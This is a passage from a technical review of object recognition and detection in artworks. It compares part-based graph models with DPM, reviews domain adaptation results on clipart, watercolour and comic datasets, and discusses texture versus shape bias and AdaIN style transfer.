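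The term max<sub>p</sub> means that only the higher-scoring label counts. If a drawn eye scores 0.2 with the photographic label and 0.9 with the art label, the part contributes 0.9 times its weight. The maximum applies to each part separately, so a picture may match the art label at the eyes and the photographic label at the mouth.

### A face that the two models rank differently

A small example shows the effect of joining every pair of parts. Suppose a head is 10 units wide and 10 high, and a model expects the left eye at (3, 7), the right eye at (7, 7) and the mouth at (5, 3). In a child's drawing, all three features sit 2 units too high. In a lopsided face, the left eye is 2 units too high, the right eye is 2 units too low and the mouth is in place.

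Let every part score 1 for appearance, and let all weights equal 1. The star model subtracts 0.1 times the squared distance of each part from its expected place in the head. The full graph ignores the head and adds, for each pair, 1 minus 0.1 times the squared change in the position of one part relative to the other. Counting each pair once gives these scores:

| | Left eye | Right eye | Mouth | Star model | Full graph |
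|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected face | (3, 7) | (7, 7) | (5, 3) | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Child's drawing | (3, 9) | (7, 9) | (5, 5) | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| Lopsided face | (3, 9) | (7, 5) | (5, 3) | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The star model scores the lopsided face higher than the child's drawing, because only two of the face's parts have moved. The full graph scores the drawing higher, because its features have kept their positions relative to one another. A DPM could shift its root upwards to follow the drawn features, but the root filter would then fit the outline of the head less well.

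### Two labels helped more than extra links

In their own tests on Photo-Art-50, Wu and colleagues always trained on 15 photographs and 15 artworks per class. Their graph model correctly classified 90% of the photographs and 89% of the artworks, compared with 85% and 80% for DPM. In detection, it had the highest AP for 42 of the 50 objects. Its AP ranged from 99.7% for bicycles to 45.6% for bats, and people were among the harder objects at 61.6%.

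The researchers also tested versions of the graph without some of its components:

| Model | Detection, mAP |
|---|---|
| Full graph, one label per part, learned weights | 71.1% |
| DPM | 83.5% |
| Full graph, two labels, no learned weights | 85.8% |
| Full graph, two labels, learned weights | 89.1% |

With one label per part, the full graph scored 12 points below DPM, even though it joins every pair of parts. A second label added 18 points, and learned weights added about 3. These results don't support the idea that a stronger model of structure explains the graph's advantage over DPM. The extra links may still help once the labels are good enough, but the study does not include the right comparison, a DPM with two labels per part.

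### Training on photographs alone

The group's claim that the graph barely loses accuracy on art comes from Cai and colleagues, who tested it with different combinations of training and test images:

| Trained on | Tested on | Graph, classification | DPM, classification | Graph, detection (mAP) | DPM, detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 85% | 88% | 89% | 96% |
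| Photographs | Art | 83% | 68% | 71% | 73% |
| Art | Art | 89% | 83% | 88% | 84% |
| Art | Photographs | 83% | 78% | 85% | 80% |

In classification, the graph trained on photographs scored only 2 points lower on art than on photographs. It reached 83% on art, 10 points above the CNN, the next best method in that test. The drop was small partly because the graph was unusually weak on photographs, where it scored below both DPM and Fisher vectors. When tested on art, the graph scored 6 points lower if it had been trained on photographs instead of art, compared with 15 points lower for DPM and 16 for the CNN.

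The graph did worse in detection, where it fell by 18 points to 71%. DPM's 73% is not significantly different, since the standard deviation was 2 points. Training on photographs instead of art lowered the graph's detection score by 17 points and DPM's by only 11. Cai and colleagues acknowledge the graph's fall when they discuss detection, but elsewhere call the graph the single exception to the general loss of accuracy. In 2019, Boulton and Hall described it as the only recognition algorithm they knew of without such a fall. That description is defensible only for classification, and even there Hall and colleagues mention the less accurate shape graph as another exception.

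A likely reason for the difference is that classification compares different models' scores on one picture, whereas detection ranks one model's scores across many pictures. For example, the horse model might score 0.4 on a painted horse, higher than any other model, and 0.5 on a painted cow, for which the cow model scores 0.6. Both pictures would still get the correct class, but the horse detector would rank the cow above the horse and lose precision. The graph's boxes must also cover every matched part, so one badly placed part can make a box inaccurate without changing the class.

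It is also unclear what the second label represented when all the training images were photographs. Cai and colleagues say the two labels were meant for photographs and art, but the graph can't learn what a drawn eye looks like without drawings. They do not explain how they obtained the second label in this case. The 2014 method needs no style labels, so k-means probably divided the photographs into two groups, perhaps by lighting or viewpoint.

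If the second label came from photographs, the model reached 83% without an art label, and the arrangement of parts may explain much of that result. If the researchers took the second label from artworks, the model did not learn from photographs alone, and the result is much less impressive. Repeating the test with one label per part would show how much the second label contributed.

### Objections to the graph

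Westlake and colleagues object that the graph needs an accurate DPM to find the parts in its training images. They judged the graph unsuitable for People-Art because DPM had done badly on that dataset. They didn't report testing the graph there, so its accuracy on People-Art is unknown.

Wu and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They use DPM only to save labelling work, and approximate part locations are enough. The dependence on DPM is therefore mainly a practical problem, since annotators could mark the parts by hand. That would take 240 points for a class with 30 training images and over 10,000 for the 1,324 people in the People-Art training set, which is laborious but possible.

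Cubist figures, such as those in the Picasso tests by Ginosar and colleagues, are a more fundamental problem because the graph relies on the parts keeping roughly the same arrangement. Moving one of eight parts changes seven of the graph's 28 pairs, but only one of the eight links in a star model such as DPM. The full graph could therefore be more sensitive than DPM to a single misplaced eye. Training on cubist paintings might reduce the weights of unreliable pairs, but the arrangement would then be less useful for distinguishing a person from other things.

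The graph model was also slow, taking 4.5 to 5 minutes per image on a desktop computer of the time. A collection of 10,000 pictures would have taken about a month.

Learned features were also more accurate in many conditions from the start. On photographs, the CNN beat the graph by 12 points after training on photographs and by 6 after training on a mixture. On art, the graph scored 89% after mixed training, 2 points more than the CNN. A year later, the fine-tuned networks of Sarvadevabhatla and colleagues scored slightly higher than the graph had, though with twice as many training images.

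The success of CNNs weakens the case for specifying eight parts and their connections in advance. It does not refute the structural thesis, because networks such as Fast R-CNN also use the arrangement of parts.

### Arrangement in current vision models

More recently, Doshi and colleagues tested whether models use arrangement by showing them visual anagrams, in which the same 16 pieces form two different objects. DINOv2 did well on this test. It resembles the Bath graph in that each of its 256 image patches can exchange information with every other, though it has 32,640 pairs instead of 28. The strength of each exchange depends on the image, whereas the graph's weights are fixed after training.

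To find out what models represent internally, Doshi and colleagues compared three sets of 60 picture pairs. In one set, the two pictures had the same pieces but showed different objects, such as a wolf and an elephant. In another, both the pieces and the objects differed. In the last, the two pictures showed the same object but had different pieces.

EVA-CLIP G/14, a transformer trained on images and text, scored 77.8% on the anagrams. In its early layers, pictures with the same pieces had the most similar features. Just past the middle of the network, the features of pictures of the same object started to become more similar, and by the final layers sharing pieces no longer affected similarity. In ResNet-50, which did badly on the anagrams, pictures with the same pieces had the most similar features through the last layer.

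BagNets process small areas of an image, and some of these areas cross the joins between pieces. Their low scores suggest that a model could not succeed by examining only the joins.

Reducing a network's reliance on texture is not enough to make it sensitive to arrangement. Doshi and colleagues examined networks trained on restyled photographs, networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images, and networks that kept only their strongest responses. All three methods increased the preference for shape over texture, but the anagram scores rose little or not at all. The usual measure of shape preference is relative, so it can rise when a network gets worse at using texture but no better at using shape.

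The anagrams are an imperfect test of Hall's thesis because the researchers generated all of them from prompts asking for a painting with a simple black paint texture on a grey background. A model trained on web images may do better because its training data included more paintings, and a model trained on labelled photographs may fail partly because the style is unfamiliar. Scores on ordinary pictures in the same style would help separate this unfamiliarity from insensitivity to the arrangement of parts.

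Doshi and colleagues also state that their test measures the configuration of whole objects, not part-based compositionality, which is the ability to represent an object as a combination of parts. Because every anagram uses the same style, a high score does not show that a model can recognize the same arrangement in different styles. A direct test would need the same wolf and elephant layouts in photographs, woodcuts and line drawings.

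## Detecting objects in clipart, watercolours and comics

Peter Hall's group hoped that a good model of structure would remove the need to train on every style. Inoue, Furuta and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Weakly-Supervised Object Detection through Progressive Domain Adaptation*, tried instead to reduce the labelling work that such training requires. Drawing a box around one object takes an annotator about 35 seconds, or 7 with a faster technique. Labels that only name the objects in a picture are easier to get, because search engines and tagged collections already supply many of them. The researchers therefore combined photographs that had boxes with artworks that had only these image-level labels. Training a detector from labels without boxes is called *weak supervision*.

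### Three small datasets

People-Art has only one class, and Photo-Art-50 has only one object per image, so Inoue and colleagues built three new test sets:

| | Images | Classes | Boxes | Boxes per image | Boxes around people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart1k | 1,000 | 20 | 3,165 | 3.2 | 37% |
| Watercolor2k | 2,000 | 6 | 3,315 | 1.7 | 75% |
| Comic2k | 2,000 | 6 | 6,389 | 3.2 | 86% |

Clipart1k has the same 20 classes as PASCAL VOC. Its images come from the scene dataset CMPlaces and the websites Openclipart and Pixabay. The researchers searched the websites for 205 kinds of scene, such as "pasture", to get full scenes with complex backgrounds.

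Watercolor2k and Comic2k cover bicycles, birds, cars, cats, dogs and people. Their images come from BAM (Behance Artistic Media), which holds millions of images from a site where artists show their work. BAM labels its images by medium, content and emotion, and 80% to 90% of the labels are correct. The researchers rejected BAM's oil paintings because most show one person in the centre, which would make detection trivial. The Picasso portraits have a similar weakness.

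According to BAM's labels, 17,814 watercolours and 52,790 comics contained at least one of the six classes. The researchers picked 2,000 at random from each group and had people draw boxes around the objects. Pictures whose objects were missing from BAM's labels could not be selected, which may have made the test slightly easier.

Some classes are very small. Clipart1k has 17 motorbikes and 21 buses, and Watercolor2k has 27 bicycles. Half of each dataset is for training, so the AP for such a class may depend on about ten test objects. That AP still counts as much towards the mAP as the AP for people.

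### Translated photographs, then guessed boxes

The researchers started with SSD300, a one-stage detector trained on 16,551 photographs from PASCAL VOC, and adapted it in two stages.

The first stage makes the photographs look like the target medium. CycleGAN, an image-translation network, learns from a set of photographs and a set of, for example, watercolours, without needing matching pairs. It learns to translate in both directions, and during training an image translated there and back has to end up close to the original. CycleGAN changes mainly colour and texture and keeps most edges, so a photographed dog stays where it was and its bounding box remains correct. The researchers fine-tuned the detector on all the translated photographs, although the translations were far from perfect imitations.

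In the second stage, the detector predicts boxes around the objects in real artworks. For each class in an artwork's image-level labels, the program keeps only the most confident box. It then fine-tunes the detector on these boxes, called *pseudo-labels*.

Suppose a clipart scene has the labels "cow" and "person", and the detector returns a horse with confidence 0.8, two people with 0.7 and 0.6, and a cow with 0.3. The program discards the horse because "horse" isn't one of the labels. It keeps the cow, despite its low confidence, and the person with confidence 0.7. The other person gets no box, so the detector learns to treat that figure as background. This must happen often in Comic2k, whose pictures contain an average of 3.2 objects from 1.1 classes, so at most about a third of the objects can get a pseudo-label.

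These are the mAP scores at an IoU threshold of 0.5, which also applies to the other scores in this section unless stated otherwise:

| SSD300 trained on | Clipart1k | Watercolor2k | Comic2k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 26.8% | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| Photographs, then translated photographs | 38.0% | 50.4% | 29.8% |
| Photographs, then pseudo-labels | 36.4% | 54.0% | 32.9% |
| Photographs, then both stages | 46.0% | 54.3% | 37.2% |
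| Photographs, then artworks with hand-drawn boxes | 55.4% | 58.4% | 46.4% |

The two stages together closed between half and two thirds of the gap between the photo-trained detector and the one fine-tuned on hand-drawn boxes. On Clipart1k, SSD300 gained 19.2 points, more than YOLOv2 (14.4) or Faster R-CNN (8.7). Inoue and colleagues suggest that SSD300 handles incomplete labels better because its training randomly zooms in and out of images.

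The last row is a weak upper bound because it reflects training on only 500 or 1,000 artworks. When the researchers added the remaining 15,814 watercolours from BAM, which had noisy labels and no boxes, the watercolour score rose to 59.1%, slightly above that bound. Adding 50,790 comics raised the Comic2k score to 42.2%. A picture library with many imperfect tags may therefore not need to draw boxes.

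### Matching features can remove useful information

Adversarial alignment needs no labels for the artworks. A second network, the domain classifier, learns to predict from the detector's features whether an image is a photograph or an artwork such as clipart. Gradient reversal, which had given disappointing results on Photo-Art-50, trains the detector to produce features that make this harder, while the detector continues to learn from photographs labelled with bounding boxes.

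Saito, Ushiku and colleagues (2018), in *Strong-Weak Distribution Alignment for Adaptive Object Detection*, found that full alignment could make a detector worse. A Faster R-CNN trained on photographs scored 27.8% on Clipart1k. Aligning the features of whole images lowered this to 25.6%, and aligning the features of proposed regions as well lowered it to 19.8%. The score on photographs also fell, from 77.5% to 73.6% with whole-image alignment and to 66.4% with both.

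Whole-image features reflect an image's layout and the number of objects in it. VOC photographs often focus on one or two objects, while clipart scenes usually contain several. Making the two sets of features match can therefore remove information the detector needs.

Saito and colleagues aligned whole images only weakly. They multiplied the domain classifier's loss for each image by (1 − p)<sup>5</sup>, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct domain. This factor is 0.00001 when p is 0.9 and about 0.03 when p is 0.5, so alignment mainly affects clipart that already resembles photographs, such as pictures of a single object. The change raised the score from 25.6% to 36.4%.

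They fully aligned the early layers because those layers describe local colour and texture, which can change without changing what an object is. This step alone added 7.5 points on watercolours but only 2.7 on clipart, as one would expect if watercolours differ from photographs mainly in local colour and texture. The complete method reached 53.3% on Watercolor2k and 38.1% on Clipart1k.

Adding photographs translated by CycleGAN raised the watercolour score to 56.7% but lowered the clipart score to 35.7%. Saito and colleagues suggest that clipart is too varied in style for CycleGAN to imitate. But in Inoue and colleagues' experiments, translation added 11.2 points on clipart and only 0.8 on watercolours. The benefit evidently depends on the detector and the rest of its training as well as the medium.

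### How false labels reinforce themselves

Teacher-student methods also work without labels for the artworks, but they let the detector produce its own. The *student* is the detector being trained, and the *teacher* is an averaged copy of it. Each round has four steps:

1. The teacher receives an artwork with a weak alteration, such as a crop or a mirror image, and predicts boxes.
2. The program discards boxes below a confidence threshold and keeps the others as pseudo-labels.
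3. The student receives a strongly altered version of the same artwork, perhaps with different colours and a rotation, and learns to predict those boxes. It also continues to train on photographs with correct boxes.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, typically by 0.1% of the difference.

Averaging protects the teacher from the student's brief mistakes. If one of the student's weights jumps from 0 to 1 for ten rounds, the teacher's copy reaches only about 0.01. Adaptive Teacher (2022), which combines this procedure with adversarial alignment, scored 49.3% on Clipart1k and 59.9% on Watercolor2k.

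Averaging does not protect against persistent mistakes. If the teacher labels a drawn dog as a cat with 0.95 confidence, the label passes the threshold, the student learns it, and the teacher's confidence in it rises as the teacher absorbs the student's weights. Missed objects cause a similar problem because the student learns that they are background. A higher threshold removes some false labels but leaves more objects unlabelled.

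Inoue and colleagues also tested their method without image-level labels to filter the detector's guesses. They kept only the most confident detection in each clipart picture and trained on that. The photo-trained detector's score fell from 26.8% to 25.3%, and the score of the detector already tuned on translated photographs fell from 38.0% to 32.7%.

The harm is greatest for objects that the detector recognizes poorly at the start. In *Self-Training and Adversarial Background Regularization for Unsupervised Domain Adaptive One-Stage Object Detection* (2019), self-training did badly on clipart sheep for this reason, while adversarial methods gained almost 9 points. Cats may be another example. Adaptive Teacher scored only 7.5% on clipart cats, while CIGAR, a graph-based method, scored 31.8% despite a lower average over all classes. This is weak evidence because the test half has only about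 25 cats.

A teacher that makes different mistakes from the student may help. In *Diffusion Domain Teacher*, He, Ji and colleagues (2025) labelled the artworks with a detector built on an image generator, and kept the averaged copy of the student as the final model. The teacher scored 47.4% on Clipart1k, and its student, which used the standard network ResNet-101, reached 55.6%. A teacher built on ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, was almost as accurate at 44.1%, but its student reached only 43.2%. He and colleagues argue that such teachers learn much the same things from photographs as their students do, so the students gain less from them. However, even the better student's score on cats fell from 10.7% to 8.3%.

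### Dogs and cats fall most, plants and bicycles least

The photo-trained detector of Saito and colleagues shows how unevenly accuracy falls. These are its scores for ten of the 20 classes:

| Object | Photographs, AP | Clipart1k, AP | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potted plant | 52.8% | 41.9% | 79% |
| Bicycle | 80.3% | 52.5% | 65% |
| Person | 80.5% | 48.7% | 60% |
| Horse | 85.0% | 36.8% | 43% |
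| Car | 85.7% | 32.8% | 38% |
| Train | 86.3% | 22.9% | 27% |
| Cow | 87.3% | 11.7% | 13% |
| Cat | 87.0% | 10.7% | 12% |
| Sofa | 69.4% | 7.3% | 11% |
| Dog | 88.3% | 6.0% | 7% |

Dogs and cats were among the easiest objects to detect in photographs but among the hardest in clipart. The detector may have relied on fur, which most clipart omits, whereas a bicycle's thin tubes and wheels look similar in photographs and drawings. Texture can't explain all the differences, though, because the detector lost as much accuracy on sofas as on cats, and it kept three times as much of its accuracy on horses as on cows. A high AP is also easier to reach for people because they are so common in Clipart1k.

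Later training overcame some of the detector's difficulties but not others. SSD300's score for cows rose from 21.6% to 72.7% after both stages of adaptation, close to the 76.1% reached with hand-labelled boxes, so the main problem with cows was the lack of drawn examples in the original training. The score for cats rose only from 2.5% to 13.5%, even with hand-labelled boxes. Either about 25 training examples were too few, or clipart cats vary too much in shape. Inoue and colleagues list highly deformed objects among the typical errors, along with small objects and overlapping ones that the detector merges.

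The three media can be compared on the six classes that all the datasets share. Averaged over these classes, the photo-trained SSD300 scored 49.6% on watercolours, 27.1% on clipart and 24.9% on comics. Fine-tuning on images from each medium with hand-drawn bounding boxes raised these scores to 58.4%, 48.1% and 46.4%. Watercolours are thus the closest to photographs for this detector, and even after fine-tuning it scored 10 to 12 points lower on clipart and comics.

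Animals are also harder to detect in watercolours than in photographs, even though watercolours can suggest fur. The detector of Saito and colleagues scored 85.6% on photographed dogs but only 21.3% on painted ones, while its score for bicycles fell less, from 82.1% to 68.8%.

### Better backbones without adaptation

The *backbone* of a detector is the network that computes its features, usually after pretraining on a much larger set of images. He and colleagues trained detectors with different backbones on VOC photographs and tested them on clipart without any adaptation:

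| Backbone | Photographs | Clipart1k |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 84.0% | 28.3% |
| ViT-Base | 84.9% | 28.6% |
| Swin-Base | 86.9% | 32.2% |
| GLIP (Swin-Tiny) | 88.1% | 39.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 91.5% | 44.1% |
| Image generator, weights frozen | 75.4% | 47.4% |

Replacing ResNet-101 with ConvNeXt added almost 16 points, bringing accuracy to 44.1%. This equals the record that *Unbiased Mean Teacher for Cross-domain Object Detection* (2020) reported with a teacher-student method and unlabelled clipart. The detector based on the image generator was the worst on photographs but the best on clipart, so accuracy on photographs is a poor guide to accuracy on art.

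*Generalized Diffusion Detector* used features from Stable Diffusion and, after training on photographs alone, scored 58.3% on Clipart1k, 68.4% on Watercolor2k and 51.9% on Comic2k. Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 2.1, with the method otherwise unchanged, lowered these scores by 5 to 7 points.

In *DINOv3* (2025), a detector built on a frozen, self-supervised backbone matched the best systems on ordinary COCO photographs. It clearly outperformed them on COCO-O, a test set that includes cartoons, paintings, sketches and tattoos, as well as photographs taken in bad weather.

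### Detectors that take class names as text

An *open-vocabulary detector* looks for image regions that match whatever class names the user supplies, instead of being limited to a fixed list. *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such detector, Grounding DINO, works. Grounding DINO receives the names as a single text, such as "aeroplane. bicycle. bird.", and a text encoder turns this into a list of vectors. The detector combines these with its image features, picks the 900 image locations that best match the text, and refines each into a box. A box's score for a class depends on how similar its features are to the class name's vector.

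Grounding DINO learned this from boxes and from images paired with text. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) tested it and another open-vocabulary detector, YOLO-World, on the three art datasets. The table shows their scores without adaptation alongside those of other methods, including the detector from *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). That detector, trained on VOC and COCO photographs, builds on RegionCLIP, which learned to match image regions with text.

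| Detector | Artworks used for adaptation | Clipart1k | Watercolor2k | Comic2k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD300, both stages (Inoue and colleagues) | with image-level labels | 46.0% | 54.3% | 37.2% |
| Strong-weak alignment (Saito and colleagues) | unlabelled | 38.1% | 53.3% | – |
| Adaptive Teacher | unlabelled | 49.3% | 59.9% | – |
| Diffusion Domain Teacher (He and colleagues) | unlabelled | 55.6% | 63.7% | 50.2% |
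| Stable Diffusion 1.5 features (*Generalized Diffusion Detector*) | none | 58.3% | 68.4% | 51.9% |
| RegionCLIP backbone (Lee and colleagues) | none | 47.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| YOLO-World-L (*VLOD-TTA*) | none | 50.6% | 55.3% | 37.9% |
| Grounding DINO-B (*VLOD-TTA*) | none | 77.9% | 70.5% | 64.7% |

Grounding DINO had the highest score on all three datasets, leading by almost 20 points on clipart. YOLO-World also accepts class names as text but did much worse, so this ability alone doesn't explain Grounding DINO's success. The review *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) found that detectors adapt better to new domains the more thoroughly they combine text and image features, with Grounding DINO ahead of GLIP and YOLO-World. It also judged such detectors to be worse than specialized adaptation methods. On these datasets, YOLO-World did score lower than the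 specialized methods, but Grounding DINO scored higher.

Grounding DINO now seems to need little extra training to detect objects in clipart. *Learning Multi-Modal Prototypes for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its zero-shot scores on six datasets. It scored 54.0% on Clipart1k but between 3.4% and 35.4% on insects, aerial photographs, fish and other underwater animals, and defects in steel. (These scores use the stricter COCO average, so the 54.0% is consistent with the 77.9% above.) Fine-tuning on ten labelled examples per class raised the clipart score by less than 5 points but raised the insect score from 12.4% to 73.0%. Part of the difference comes from the class names, which are everyday words for clipart and scientific ones such as "Coleoptera" for insects.

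Inoue and colleagues chose clipart, watercolours and comics because they were very different from photographs. *FSOD-VFM* (2026), which describes a detector that needs no fine-tuning, now groups Clipart1k with datasets similar to natural images.

### Are comparisons across the years fair?

The scores are a fair measure of how well the best available detectors work on these pictures, but a poor basis for ranking adaptation methods, which differ in backbone, pretraining data and the artworks they are allowed to use. The test sets also differ. Saito and colleagues adapted to all 1,000 clipart images, without using their labels, and then tested on the same images, whereas Inoue and colleagues tested on 500 held-out images.

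Lee and colleagues tested how pretraining affects detection in driving scenes. Their baseline, without their additions, scored 44.9% with an older backbone and 47.7% with RegionCLIP's. ACIA, the best earlier adaptation method, scored 47.9% with the older backbone, so changing the backbone raised the score nearly as much as changing the method. New methods often produce gains of this size. For example, *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2026) reports improvements of 2.5 to 3.5 points on the three art datasets over the strongest earlier method trained only on photographs.

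Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024) warn in *Align and Distill* that weak baselines can also exaggerate progress. On Watercolor2k, the photo-trained baseline scored 49.6% in tests by Inoue and colleagues, 44.6% in those by Saito and colleagues and 42.1% in those by He and colleagues. He and colleagues' method scored 21.6 points above their own baseline, but only 14.1 points above Inoue and colleagues' baseline from 2018.

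Published scores for the same method can also differ. *Supervision Interpolation via LossMix* (2023) reports 50.3% on Clipart1k, 3.5 points more than Adaptive Teacher. This implies a score of 46.8% for Adaptive Teacher, which He and colleagues list at 49.3%. *DA-Mamba* (2025) describes 54.8% on Watercolor2k as a new record, although Adaptive Teacher had reached 59.9% three years earlier. The claim may refer only to one-stage detectors, but SSD300, which is also one-stage, had reached 59.1% in 2018 with the help of BAM's labels.

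## Training on photographs restyled as paintings

Detectors trained on photographs miss most dogs in clipart, perhaps because they rely on fur, which most clipart dogs lack. One remedy is to restyle the training photographs to look like many different paintings, so that texture is no longer a clue to what an object is. The idea comes from research on *texture bias*, a network's tendency to classify objects by texture instead of shape. Restyling also saves labelling work, because it doesn't move the people in a photograph and their bounding boxes remain correct.

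### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether CNNs recognize objects the way people do. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings. But a network trained on photographs might fail on drawings simply because they are unfamiliar, so the researchers also made pictures that look more like photographs, in which shape and texture indicate different objects.

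They started with 160 photographs of objects, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They combined these into 1,280 *cue-conflict* images using style transfer, which gives one image the surface appearance of another. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. All four CNNs tested had correctly classified the original objects and textures.

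Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not favour shape or texture. The *shape bias* is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The CNNs ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. People identified a cat in an image that most networks classified as an elephant.

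To test whether the training images caused this preference for texture, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet. They restyled every ImageNet photograph once, each time using a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the network's design did not make the texture bias unavoidable.

Repainting also made images much harder to classify from small patches. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones, even after training on them. The accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 fell less, from 93% to 79%.

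However, the 81% may overstate how much the network learned about shape. Its training images and the test images both came from style transfer, though from different algorithms. A network that has learned to ignore the textures that style transfer adds will do well on this test even if it has only a limited ability to recognize objects by their overall shape. Doshi and colleagues saw little or no improvement on their visual anagrams after similar training.

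### Texture or small details?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question whether the original CNNs were biased towards texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed texture in a cue-conflict image covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture an advantage. The textures also contain pieces of shape. The test may have biased the human viewers towards shape, because the icons on the answer buttons were silhouettes.

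Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They smoothed away texture with a filter, or cut images into squares and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 shuffle disrupts the overall shape, while a 6 × 6 shuffle also breaks up smaller parts such as a head. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each viewer kept:

| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
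| CLIP (transformer) | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |

The researchers conclude that standard CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Their comparison is somewhat biased against the texture hypothesis, because the changes differed in strength. By their measures, smoothing with almost the same settings left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape, so a stronger filter might have hurt ResNet-50 more.

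For artworks, it may not matter much which side is right. A sketch of a dog omits the fur and may also reduce the eye to a dot. A network that depends on small details will have trouble with both changes.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the way shape bias is calculated. A model that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score, 80%, as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The problem is serious in practice, because CNNs that could choose from all the ImageNet classes instead of 16 categories identified on average only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the cue-conflict images.

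Kim and colleagues built a test from ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as clocks, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But no image in the new test combines two objects, so the test measures how well a model can use each cue by itself. A network that uses both well might still follow texture when they disagree.

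### Shape bias in newer models

Models that learn from images and text generally have a higher shape bias than the CNNs of 2018. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested chat models from 2023 and 2024 on the cue-conflict images. Most models chose shape more often than texture, and asking for one or the other in the prompt could move the shape bias between 49% and 72%.

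Text may also help during training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that classifiers trained with guidance from language rely more on shape and less on texture. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes generative models as relying much more on shape than traditional CNNs do, although the results vary greatly between objects. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 also relied more on shape than on texture in the new test by Kim and colleagues.

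The highest shape bias comes from training that imitates the development of human eyesight from birth to the age of 25. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on images that were blurred at first, with little contrast or colour, and gradually became clearer. The version with the strongest shape bias reached 90%, against 34% for the same network trained only on clear images. A more balanced version reached 83% but lost 4 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

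| | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | about 60% |
| Chat models of 2023 and 2024, choosing from a list | 53% to 74% |
| ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 81% |
| ResNet-50, trained on gradually clearer images | 90% |
| Humans | 96% |

Lu and colleagues also used a test in which the elements of a scene form a larger abstract shape. Their most shape-biased network, this time trained on ImageNet, recognized 36% of these shapes. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images recognized 14%, compared with 9% for a standard ResNet-50 and 15% for GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024. Training on repainted photographs evidently teaches a network to disregard texture, but teaches it little about shapes made up of separate things. The same weakness could matter in art, where a viewer may have to read a few loose strokes together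 as a person.

### How AdaIN repaints a photograph

Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet with a method called *adaptive instance normalization* (AdaIN). Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, designed it to apply the style of any picture to any other in three steps:

1. The first layers of an already trained CNN convert the photograph and the painting into channels, each a map of one pattern.
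2. In every channel, AdaIN shifts and stretches the photograph's values until they have the same mean and standard deviation as the painting's.
3. A second network, the decoder, turns the adjusted channels back into an image.

If x is a channel of the photograph and y is the same channel of the painting, the second step is

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) × (x − μ(x)) ÷ σ(x) + μ(y)

where μ is the mean over all positions and σ the standard deviation.

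Suppose a channel responds to thick brushstrokes and has only two positions. In the photograph its values are 2 on the left and 6 on the right, so the mean is 4 and the standard deviation 2. In the painting they are 13 on the left and 7 on the right, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The new values are

left: 3 × (2 − 4) ÷ 2 + 10 = 7

right: 3 × (6 − 4) ÷ 2 + 10 = 13

The channel now has the painting's higher average, so the decoder will produce more thick brushstrokes. But the right side still has the higher value, as in the photograph, even though the painting's thickest strokes were on the left. AdaIN copies how much of each pattern the painting contains but not where it occurs, so a person in the photograph keeps roughly the same outline and the box still fits.

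AdaIN is also fast enough to repaint a large dataset. It took 0.027 seconds to repaint a 256 × 256 pixel picture, while an earlier method that gradually adjusts each image took about 14 seconds. At those speeds, repainting 58,672 such pictures would take less than half an hour with AdaIN and almost ten days with the earlier method.

### StyleCOCO

Kadish, Risi and Løvlie applied the idea to object detection in *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer*. They first tried a smaller change, building a detector on the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on Stylized-ImageNet. This detector did not significantly outperform one built on a network trained on ordinary ImageNet.

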